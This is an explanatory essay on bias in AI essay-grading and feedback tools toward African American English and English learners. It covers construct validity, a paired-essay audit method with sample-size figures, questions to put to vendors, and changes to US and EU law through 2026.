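The two sides disagree about what has happened since 1974. Ellwanger (2024), in *Fifty Years of 'Students' Right to Their Own Language'*, calls the resolution the greatest shift ever in the teaching of writing, while the 2020 committee complained that decades of research had not led to widespread change. The resolution may have changed scholarship more than it changed how teachers grade.

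### What is the grade supposed to measure?

Much of this dispute is about what schools should value, but people on most sides could accept a narrower rule for grading. A language feature may fairly lower a score only if it is part of the *construct*, which in educational testing means the knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure. If a feature outside the construct lowers scores, the difference between students' scores is partly "construct-irrelevant". The usual example is a maths problem written in difficult English, which can end up testing reading instead of maths.

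Suppose the Montgomery essay deserves 9 out of 10 for history and 4 out of 10 for standard English, while a classmate's deserves 7 and 9. A teacher who gives language 30 percent of the grade gets

- Montgomery essay: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5
- classmate's essay: 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.6

The weaker historian comes out slightly ahead, so a college that read these as history grades would draw the wrong conclusion. If language counted for 5 percent, the grades would be 8.75 and 7.1. England's GCSE history exams, which students take at about 16, openly set aside roughly 5 percent of the marks for spelling, punctuation, grammar and specialist terms. A school may reasonably decide that historians should write standard English, but it should tell students so and how much it counts.

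The 1974 committee's simpler solution was to test whether students can think and write in their own dialects, and to test their mastery of edited American English separately if a school also needs to measure it. With two scores, a teacher can see that the Montgomery student understands the boycott and needs help with verbs, which the combined score of 7.5 hides.

Language can still fairly affect a history grade when it makes the student's meaning unclear. A grader can't give credit for a cause that the student didn't manage to express, as with the vague answers about sound in the German physics study. But the meaning of *people was already organized* is clear, so a grader who takes off a point for it is measuring something other than history. The same is true of a model that takes off a point after being told to ignore grammar, as two models did in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment.

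The answer changes for a language test. If the test is meant to measure standard written English, the student should lose a point for *people was*, and the quality of the argument about Robinson should not affect the score. The table applies this to two features of the essay and one error that the student didn't make but might have.

| Feature | Feedback on the history essay | Editing, if the student asks for standard English | Test of standard English |
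|---|---|---|---|
| *Robinson print the flyers* | Mention the past-tense pattern once | Change to *printed* | Lowers the score |
| *been talking* | Mention it, and ask what it means | Ask, then write *had been talking* or *had long been talking* | Lowers the score |
| Dating Parks's arrest to 1956 | Point out that it was 1955 | Flag it, but don't change it silently | No effect |

The first column is a compromise, closest to Delpit's position. Zorn would want more than one mention, and the 2020 committee might object to any comment that treats *printed* as the form to aim for. The tool should correct nothing during the language test itself, because its corrections would supply the skill that the test measures.

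Language tests don't all measure the same thing, though. The screening tests that schools use to identify English learners are meant to check whether a child knows English. An AAE speaker who writes *people was* knows English very well, so neither that form nor a missing *-s* should count as evidence that the child is still learning it. Lowering a score for these forms may be fair on a test of standard English but unfair on a test of English proficiency.

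A test can also accurately measure what it is meant to measure and still be a bad idea, if its scores don't suit the decisions people base on them. In 1974 the publishers of the SAT, a US college admissions test, added a section on standard written English. NCTE (1974) asked them to remove it, arguing that it ignored students' ability to write logically and imaginatively, and that colleges would use the scores for admissions and placement whatever warnings the test makers gave. CCCC's committee gave a similar example from one large American city, where employers were hiring telephone repairmen with a test designed to predict success in reading difficult texts.

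### One default for everyone

Most of the arguments so far would apply equally to a strict human teacher, but Smith and colleagues describe a problem particular to models. They use the term "standard AI-generated language ideology" for the process in which AI-generated text, by defaulting to standard American English, reinforces the belief that this is the most appropriate way to write. This can happen even if a chatbot never criticizes anyone's grammar. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and because a chatbot answers every question in fluent standard English, they may come to associate that kind of English with correct information.

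This is plausible but untested. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how the default affects speakers of other varieties, and they rely mainly on research about classrooms. Newspapers and textbooks have also long had nearly the same default. Unlike them, a chatbot replies to the student personally and can turn the student's own sentence into standard English in a second.

Scale matters for grading too. Suppose that three in ten history teachers take points off for AAE verbs. A student with six randomly chosen teachers has about a 1 in 1,400 chance that all of them are strict. If all six teachers instead grade with the same model and it takes points off, the student loses points in every class, without the occasional lenient reader. But the company that makes the model could also fix the problem in all six classes at once, which no reformer could do with human teachers.

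Having the model answer in the student's own variety, the obvious remedy, has its own dangers. When Fleisig and colleagues asked GPT models to imitate the writer's style, native speakers found the results more stereotyped. Smith and colleagues add that outsiders can use convincing imitations to pose as members of a community, as Russian misinformation bots have done by posing as Black Americans. Imitation can also hide where language comes from, as with a "Gen Z Translator" add-on for ChatGPT that they say often produced African American English (AAE) and labelled it youth slang. But a model that refuses to write AAE fails the people who want it to, so Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way for popular models to "win".

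The dilemma is milder for a writing tool, because it can treat the student's text and its own feedback differently. It can leave *been talking* in the essay and explain in plain standard English why the sentence works. It doesn't need to write "you been making a strong point" to show respect, though it can still write AAE for a student who asks for it.

Smith and colleagues also worry that speakers of other varieties get worse answers, which would push them to use standard English with chatbots. Their example isn't very convincing. Someone writing in Indian English turned down an invitation to speak at a seminar, and ChatGPT, which should have replied as the organizer, turned down the invitation again. The letter was almost entirely in standard English, so its variety may have had little to do with the mistake.

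### What do students and speakers want?

Few people have asked students whether writing tools should hold them to standard academic English. The best evidence on model replies comes from an experiment by Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues (2025), in which 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 users of queer slang answered questions with help from a chatbot that used either standard English or the participant's own variety. Both groups relied more on suggestions in standard English, and the AAE speakers also trusted the standard version more and preferred it.

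This is a fairly strong reason not to make imitation the default. It is weaker evidence that AAE speakers would dislike a chatbot that spoke their variety well, since a clumsy imitation could produce the same result. The participants may also have learned to associate standard English with competence, in which case their preference partly comes from the ideology that Smith and colleagues describe. They also weren't students getting comments on an essay.

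Evidence of how students view their own writing comes mostly from individual accounts, and these differ. Delpit's doctoral student wanted "the more formal language" and felt cheated when nobody taught it. Franz, Hudley and colleagues interviewed a Black graduate who had mastered code-switching at a school for gifted students after noticing that answers in dialect earned less praise. Code-switching felt like wearing a mask, and the graduate was relieved not to need it at a historically Black college. The two accounts are compatible, since a student may want to learn the standard and also resent having to use it to be taken seriously.

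In *Mesh It, Y'all*, Hutchison and Morris describe workshops at the University of Memphis in which writing tutors invited students to blend their home language into academic prose. Students could experiment more safely because the tutors don't grade them, but for the same reason the workshops can't show how many students would do the same in a graded essay.

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AAE-speaking students, or English learners, what a writing tool should do with their grammar. A useful survey would ask about correction, grading and replies separately, because the Montgomery student might want the tool to fix the verbs on request, take no points off for them in history, and reply in standard English. It should also include parents and teachers from students' own communities, whom Delpit wanted to have a full say in deciding what instruction serves their children. The answers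 would probably differ between a student who speaks AAE at home and one who arrived from China last year.

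## What can schools and toolmakers change?

School districts and companies that sell classroom software can decide what a language model scores, what the prompt contains, what kinds of correction a student can choose and what a teacher checks. Districts can make these changes even though they can't retrain a model, and so can the many companies that build on somebody else's. The changes are also much cheaper than the training remedies researchers have tried. The evidence for them is uneven, and it is strongest for leaving student labels out of the prompt.

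### Scores and prompts

Separate scores for ideas and language, much as the 1974 committee of writing teachers proposed, would show what a tool took points off for. The score for ideas could still be unfair, since two models took points off essays for their language after explicit instructions not to. Sending the essay to the model separately for each score might help, because the model wouldn't judge the argument right after listing the student's mistakes, and a toolmaker could test this in an afternoon.

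The language score also needs its own criteria. In *Effective use of AI to support EAL learners*, Beakes, who trains teachers for the Bell Foundation, suggests using AI to write rubrics for the language that a particular task demands. (EAL, the British term, stands for English as an additional language, and the foundation is a charity that works with these students.) A history essay might require the past tense for events and phrases that link causes to effects. Students can act on a criterion like "uses the past tense for past events" much more easily than on "clear, correct English".

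The prompt should then state what to do about particular features, for example:

> Score the historical argument only. Missing verb endings, missing articles and Spanish words do not change this score if the meaning is clear. If the meaning is unclear, quote the sentence and leave it for the teacher. Hold every essay to the same standard of evidence.

The last sentence is there because, in the maths experiment, a prompt meant to protect AAE also loosened the rubric and raised nearly everyone's scores. A school that rewrites its prompt should keep the rubric fixed and score the same essays before and after, because it may otherwise mistake more lenient scoring for fairer scoring.

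### Labels, corrections and review

Leaving "English learner" out of the prompt should remove most of the shift that the label causes. Tan and colleagues found that such labels often had around ten times the effect of students' real characteristics or their essays' features. Labeling every student isn't a good alternative, because describing a student as White also changed the feedback. Words typical of the "Hispanic" feedback became 18 percent more common than with no label, and words typical of the "Black" feedback became 34 percent more common.

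Tan and colleagues don't think removing labels is enough, because a model still needs some guidance on how to respond to a student's needs. A teacher can provide this by naming the goal, such as practising the past tense. Beakes gives similar advice, and cites research in England in which proficiency in English explained four to six times as much of the variation in achievement as gender, free school meals and ethnicity combined. The EAL label is a poor guide to proficiency, since it covers both new arrivals and children who have spoken English all their lives. But naming a goal works only if the teacher has assessed the student recently, and Beakes describes the evidence on using AI for that assessment as mixed.

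Students could also choose whether the tool points out patterns, corrects grammar, or rewrites the text in a formal style. Offering the choice won't do much by itself, because models often rewrite a text even when told to make minimal edits. The toolmaker has to enforce the choice with ordinary software. If a student picks "grammar only" and the model changes nine of the twelve words in a sentence, a program can count the changes and withhold the revision. It can also show the other revised sentences one at a time, beside the originals.

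The choice students like best may not teach them the most. Beakes warns that constant automatic correction may limit language development, because learning a language takes sustained effort. For an exercise on the past tense, a teacher might reasonably switch off the other two options.

Teacher review has some support from the trial in which undergraduates revised better when teaching assistants could draw on a model's suggestions, but that trial didn't test whether the assistants removed any bias. A teacher who reads one essay at a time may catch an absurd score, such as 0 out of 100 for a decent essay, but can't notice that AAE speakers lose a tenth of a point on average. Teachers may also share the model's biases or defer to a score already on the screen. For a sample of essays, they should write down their own score before they see the model's.

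### Two versions of the same essay

To find a small average gap, a district needs many essays and a fair comparison. Suppose it uses a tool that scores the history in eighth-grade essays from 1 to 6, and wants to know whether AAE verb forms lower the score. It could run this audit:

1. Collect past essays in which students used these forms, from at least two assignments, and remove the names.
2. Ask somebody who knows AAE well to copy each essay and change only the listed forms. *The boycott work because people was already organized* becomes *The boycott worked because people were already organized*. Spelling, vocabulary and the order of ideas stay the same. A chatbot shouldn't do this job, because it would probably change more.
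3. Have a second reader check that both versions make the same claims, and drop any pair that fails. *Been talking* may have to stay in both versions, since its standard equivalent can lose some of the meaning.
4. Score the two versions in separate sessions and in random order, with the settings that teachers normally use. Score the original once more as well, to see how much the tool's scores vary when nothing has changed.
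5. For each pair, subtract the original's score from the standard version's.

Starting from real essays that contain non-standard forms is better than adding those forms to clean essays, because an editor can easily add more than any student would use. However, the district needs enough of these essays to start from.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding, *d*, and on the standard deviation of the differences, *s*:

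n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, meaning it will detect a true gap of *d* four times in five. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 points, n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 pairs. Finding a gap half that size takes four times as many pairs, or 784.

Pairing saves a lot of work. If the district instead compared essays by different students, and scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, it would need about 1,570 essays in each group to detect the same gap. The result would also be harder to interpret, because one group might know more history.

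Say the 196 pairs come out like this:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Standard version scores 1 point higher | 35 |
| No difference | 145 |
| Original scores 1 point higher | 16 |

The standard versions gain 35 − 16 = 19 points in total, an average of 0.097. The standard deviation is about 0.5, so the standard error is 0.5/√196, or 0.036, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. The tool seems to score AAE verb forms lower. The average difference is small, but 35 students would have got another point for the same history. Some of those changes are random, and the repeated scores from step 4 show roughly how many to expect by chance.

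If much of the spread is random, the district can score each version several times and average the results. If all of it were random, four scores per version would halve the standard deviation, and 49 pairs would be enough. The total amount of scoring would stay the same, and there would be 147 fewer essays to edit.

An audit that finds no significant gap hasn't shown that there is none. An average of 0.03 with the same standard error is compatible with a true gap of 0.10. Learner English and mixed Spanish-English also each need their own set of pairs. Four separate audits at the 5 percent level have about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

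The audit also tests only the forms on the list. If a tool underrates students from China or Japan because of plain sentences or unfamiliar ways of organizing an essay, correcting their verbs won't reveal it. Changing those features without changing the essay's quality is much harder, and perhaps impossible. The audit doesn't show whether the scores are right either, since a tool that gave every essay a 4 would pass. Its result applies only to the model and prompt that the district tested, so the district needs to repeat the audit after an update.

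Comments need a separate test. The district can submit each essay with and without the English-learner label, as Tan and colleagues did, and have teachers count the comments on evidence and argument, since word shares can't show whether the label removes any of these comments. Comparing words instead would require more essays, because the lists of distinctive words in that study stabilized after about 300 essays per condition. The lists for labels such as "English learner" overlapped by only 63 to 72 percent between the study's two assignments, which is a good reason to test more than one assignment.

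### What to ask a vendor

Most platforms keep their prompts private and, according to Tan and colleagues, don't disclose the teaching priorities that guide their feedback. Companies can publish more. Turnitin and Pangram, for example, report how often their detectors wrongly flag second-language writers, although no outsider has checked most of those figures.

WGU Labs, which develops and studies education technology, advises colleges to ask vendors how their systems handle language variation, request demonstrations with varied student personas, and check whether the feedback separates knowledge of the subject from language conventions. This advice is opinion, but the questions are good. I would be warier of personas written by the vendor, because it can pick the ones that work and because describing a student's background may itself change the feedback. A district learns more by testing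 the system with its own pairs of essays.

Before signing a contract, it could also ask:

- Which fields from student records can reach the model, and can the district switch them off?
- What instructions does the model get about grammar, dialects and other languages?
- Has the company compared English learners with other students whose essays got the same human score? Has it tested AAE separately?
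- Does it keep students' essays or train models on them?
- Will it warn the district before it changes the model?

A company may refuse to show its full prompt because competitors could copy it, but it has less reason to refuse an audit, which needs only the scores.

### Guidance for teachers

Beakes advises schools to settle their language policy before choosing tools, so that the choice of software doesn't determine the policy. The policy should cover when students may use their home languages and which messages to families need a human interpreter. Schools should also check translations in every language they use, because AI tends to be less accurate in languages with little text online.

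One of Beakes's examples shows why teachers need to check a chatbot's output. A chatbot simplified a passage about digestive enzymes for students in the early stages of learning English. The original explains that amylase is one of the *carbohydrase* enzymes. The simplified version omits that word, although the lesson was about types of enzyme and Beakes presents the new text as easier to read without any loss of content. A student could understand every sentence and still miss a term that the exam may ask for. Beakes does tell teachers to look for missing vocabulary, and adds that simplified texts are poor models for the writing students will later have to do.

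The European Commission has also updated its guidelines for teachers on AI and student data. They now cover generative AI and human oversight, but aren't binding (Digital Watch, *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*).

### US law since 2025

The main US laws on English learners haven't changed. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied it to San Francisco schools that taught Chinese-speaking students in English without extra help. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 requires "appropriate action to overcome language barriers". In *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), an appeals court held that schools must base programs for English learners on a sound theory and carry them out properly, and that the programs must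 work. A district that makes a feedback tool part of such a program should arguably be able to show that the tool helps.

The federal government has changed how it interprets and enforces these laws. In August 2025, the Education Department withdrew a 2015 letter that explained schools' duties to English learners (Najarro, 2025, *Trump Admin. Quietly Rescinds Guidance on English Learners' Rights*). The department told K-12 Dive that the letter was "not aligned" with the administration's priorities. The *TESOL Statement on the Rescission of Guidance on Serving Multilingual Learners* (TESOL International Association, 2025) opposed the decision but noted that it didn't change the law or the duties of states and districts.

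A Justice Department memo from the month before may matter more, because it weakens the usual link between English learners and Title VI. According to MLAC's *Education Department quietly removes rules for teaching English learners*, the memo cited case law under which treating people differently because they aren't proficient in English is not, on its face, national-origin discrimination.

The biggest change for automated grading came in July 2026, when the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed the department's rules on disparate impact, the unequal effects of a policy that looks neutral. The department objected that these rules let demographic data alone establish a violation, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The change took effect on July 24, according to NJSBA's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds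 Title VI Regulations*, and the law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the department did not invite public comment first.

A model that scores AAE or learner English lower is a typical case of disparate impact, because the school gives everyone the same tool and intends no harm. The department's Title VI rules no longer cover disparate impact. Even before that change, families couldn't sue under those rules, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't enforce them. Feedback that changes because the prompt contains the word *Hispanic* is closer to the different treatment that Title VI still forbids. But a court would have to find intent, and it isn't obvious whose intent a model's comment would show.

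Further withdrawals followed in the autumn. The Education and Justice departments said that seven civil-rights guidance documents, whose subjects included protections for English learners, "are no longer enforceable" (Walsh, 2026, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*). In early December, the Education Department rescinded 118 guidance documents (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*), including the previous administration's guidance on AI bias in schools (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*).

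A complaint to the department is also less likely now to lead to an investigation. The department's civil-rights office lost half its staff in March 2025. Of the cases it resolved from then until September, it dismissed 90 percent without investigating, compared with 49 to 81 percent in earlier years, according to a GAO report summarized by the teachers' union NEA (2026).

### The EU's rules for grading tools

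The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, including some in education. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification from assessment that only helps students improve.

| What a school uses the tool for | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
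| Scoring essays that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Progress reports that also inform the teacher's grades | Yes |
| Feedback with no effect on grades | No |
| Placing new students in beginner or advanced classes | Yes |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | No |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a grading tool stays in the high-risk class even if a teacher approves each score, because the tool's purpose stays the same. The draft excludes plagiarism checks from that class because they examine finished work done without supervision. It doesn't mention AI-writing detectors for homework, but the same reason would seem to apply to them.

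The distinction leaves a large gap in protection for multilingual students. If a tool gives extra corrections to students labelled English learners, the high-risk rules would usually not cover those corrections, because they appear in feedback and not in a grade.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties will not apply to these educational uses until December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The 2030 deadline will often apply to state schools.

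Makers will then have to tell schools how accurate a system is and, under the European Commission's *Article 13*, how it performs for particular groups "when appropriate". Schools will have to follow the maker's instructions and have competent, trained people oversee the system. If a school has reason to think a system endangers fundamental rights, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the school to inform the maker and the authorities and stop using it. A bad enough audit result could trigger this duty.

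A lighter duty already requires anyone who makes or uses an AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people the system affects. The amended text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. At a school with many English learners, sensible training would cover how these tools treat those students' writing.

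### Does a variety of English count?

None of these laws clearly protects a particular variety of English. Title VI doesn't list language. A penalty for AAE grammar falls mostly on Black students, but not all Black students, and a school could argue that the tool reacts to verb forms, not race.

The Equal Educational Opportunities Act offers a better argument because it refers to language barriers. In 1979, a federal judge in Michigan applied it to Black children in Ann Arbor whose teachers hadn't considered the variety of English they spoke at home when teaching them to read. The judge ordered the district to help teachers recognize that variety and use that knowledge in reading lessons. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned teachers, not software.

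The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language but leaves open whether that covers Nigerian English or a learner's English. The AI Act's phrase "groups of persons" could include speakers of a particular variety of English, but a toolmaker might report results only for girls and boys.

The amended Act also lets makers and schools use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, but only if other data, including anonymized data, isn't sufficient. A paired audit can often avoid using sensitive data because it compares two versions of an essay.

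The laws also don't limit how large a gap in scores can be, so a district should decide, before it sees any results, how large a gap would make it stop using the tool.
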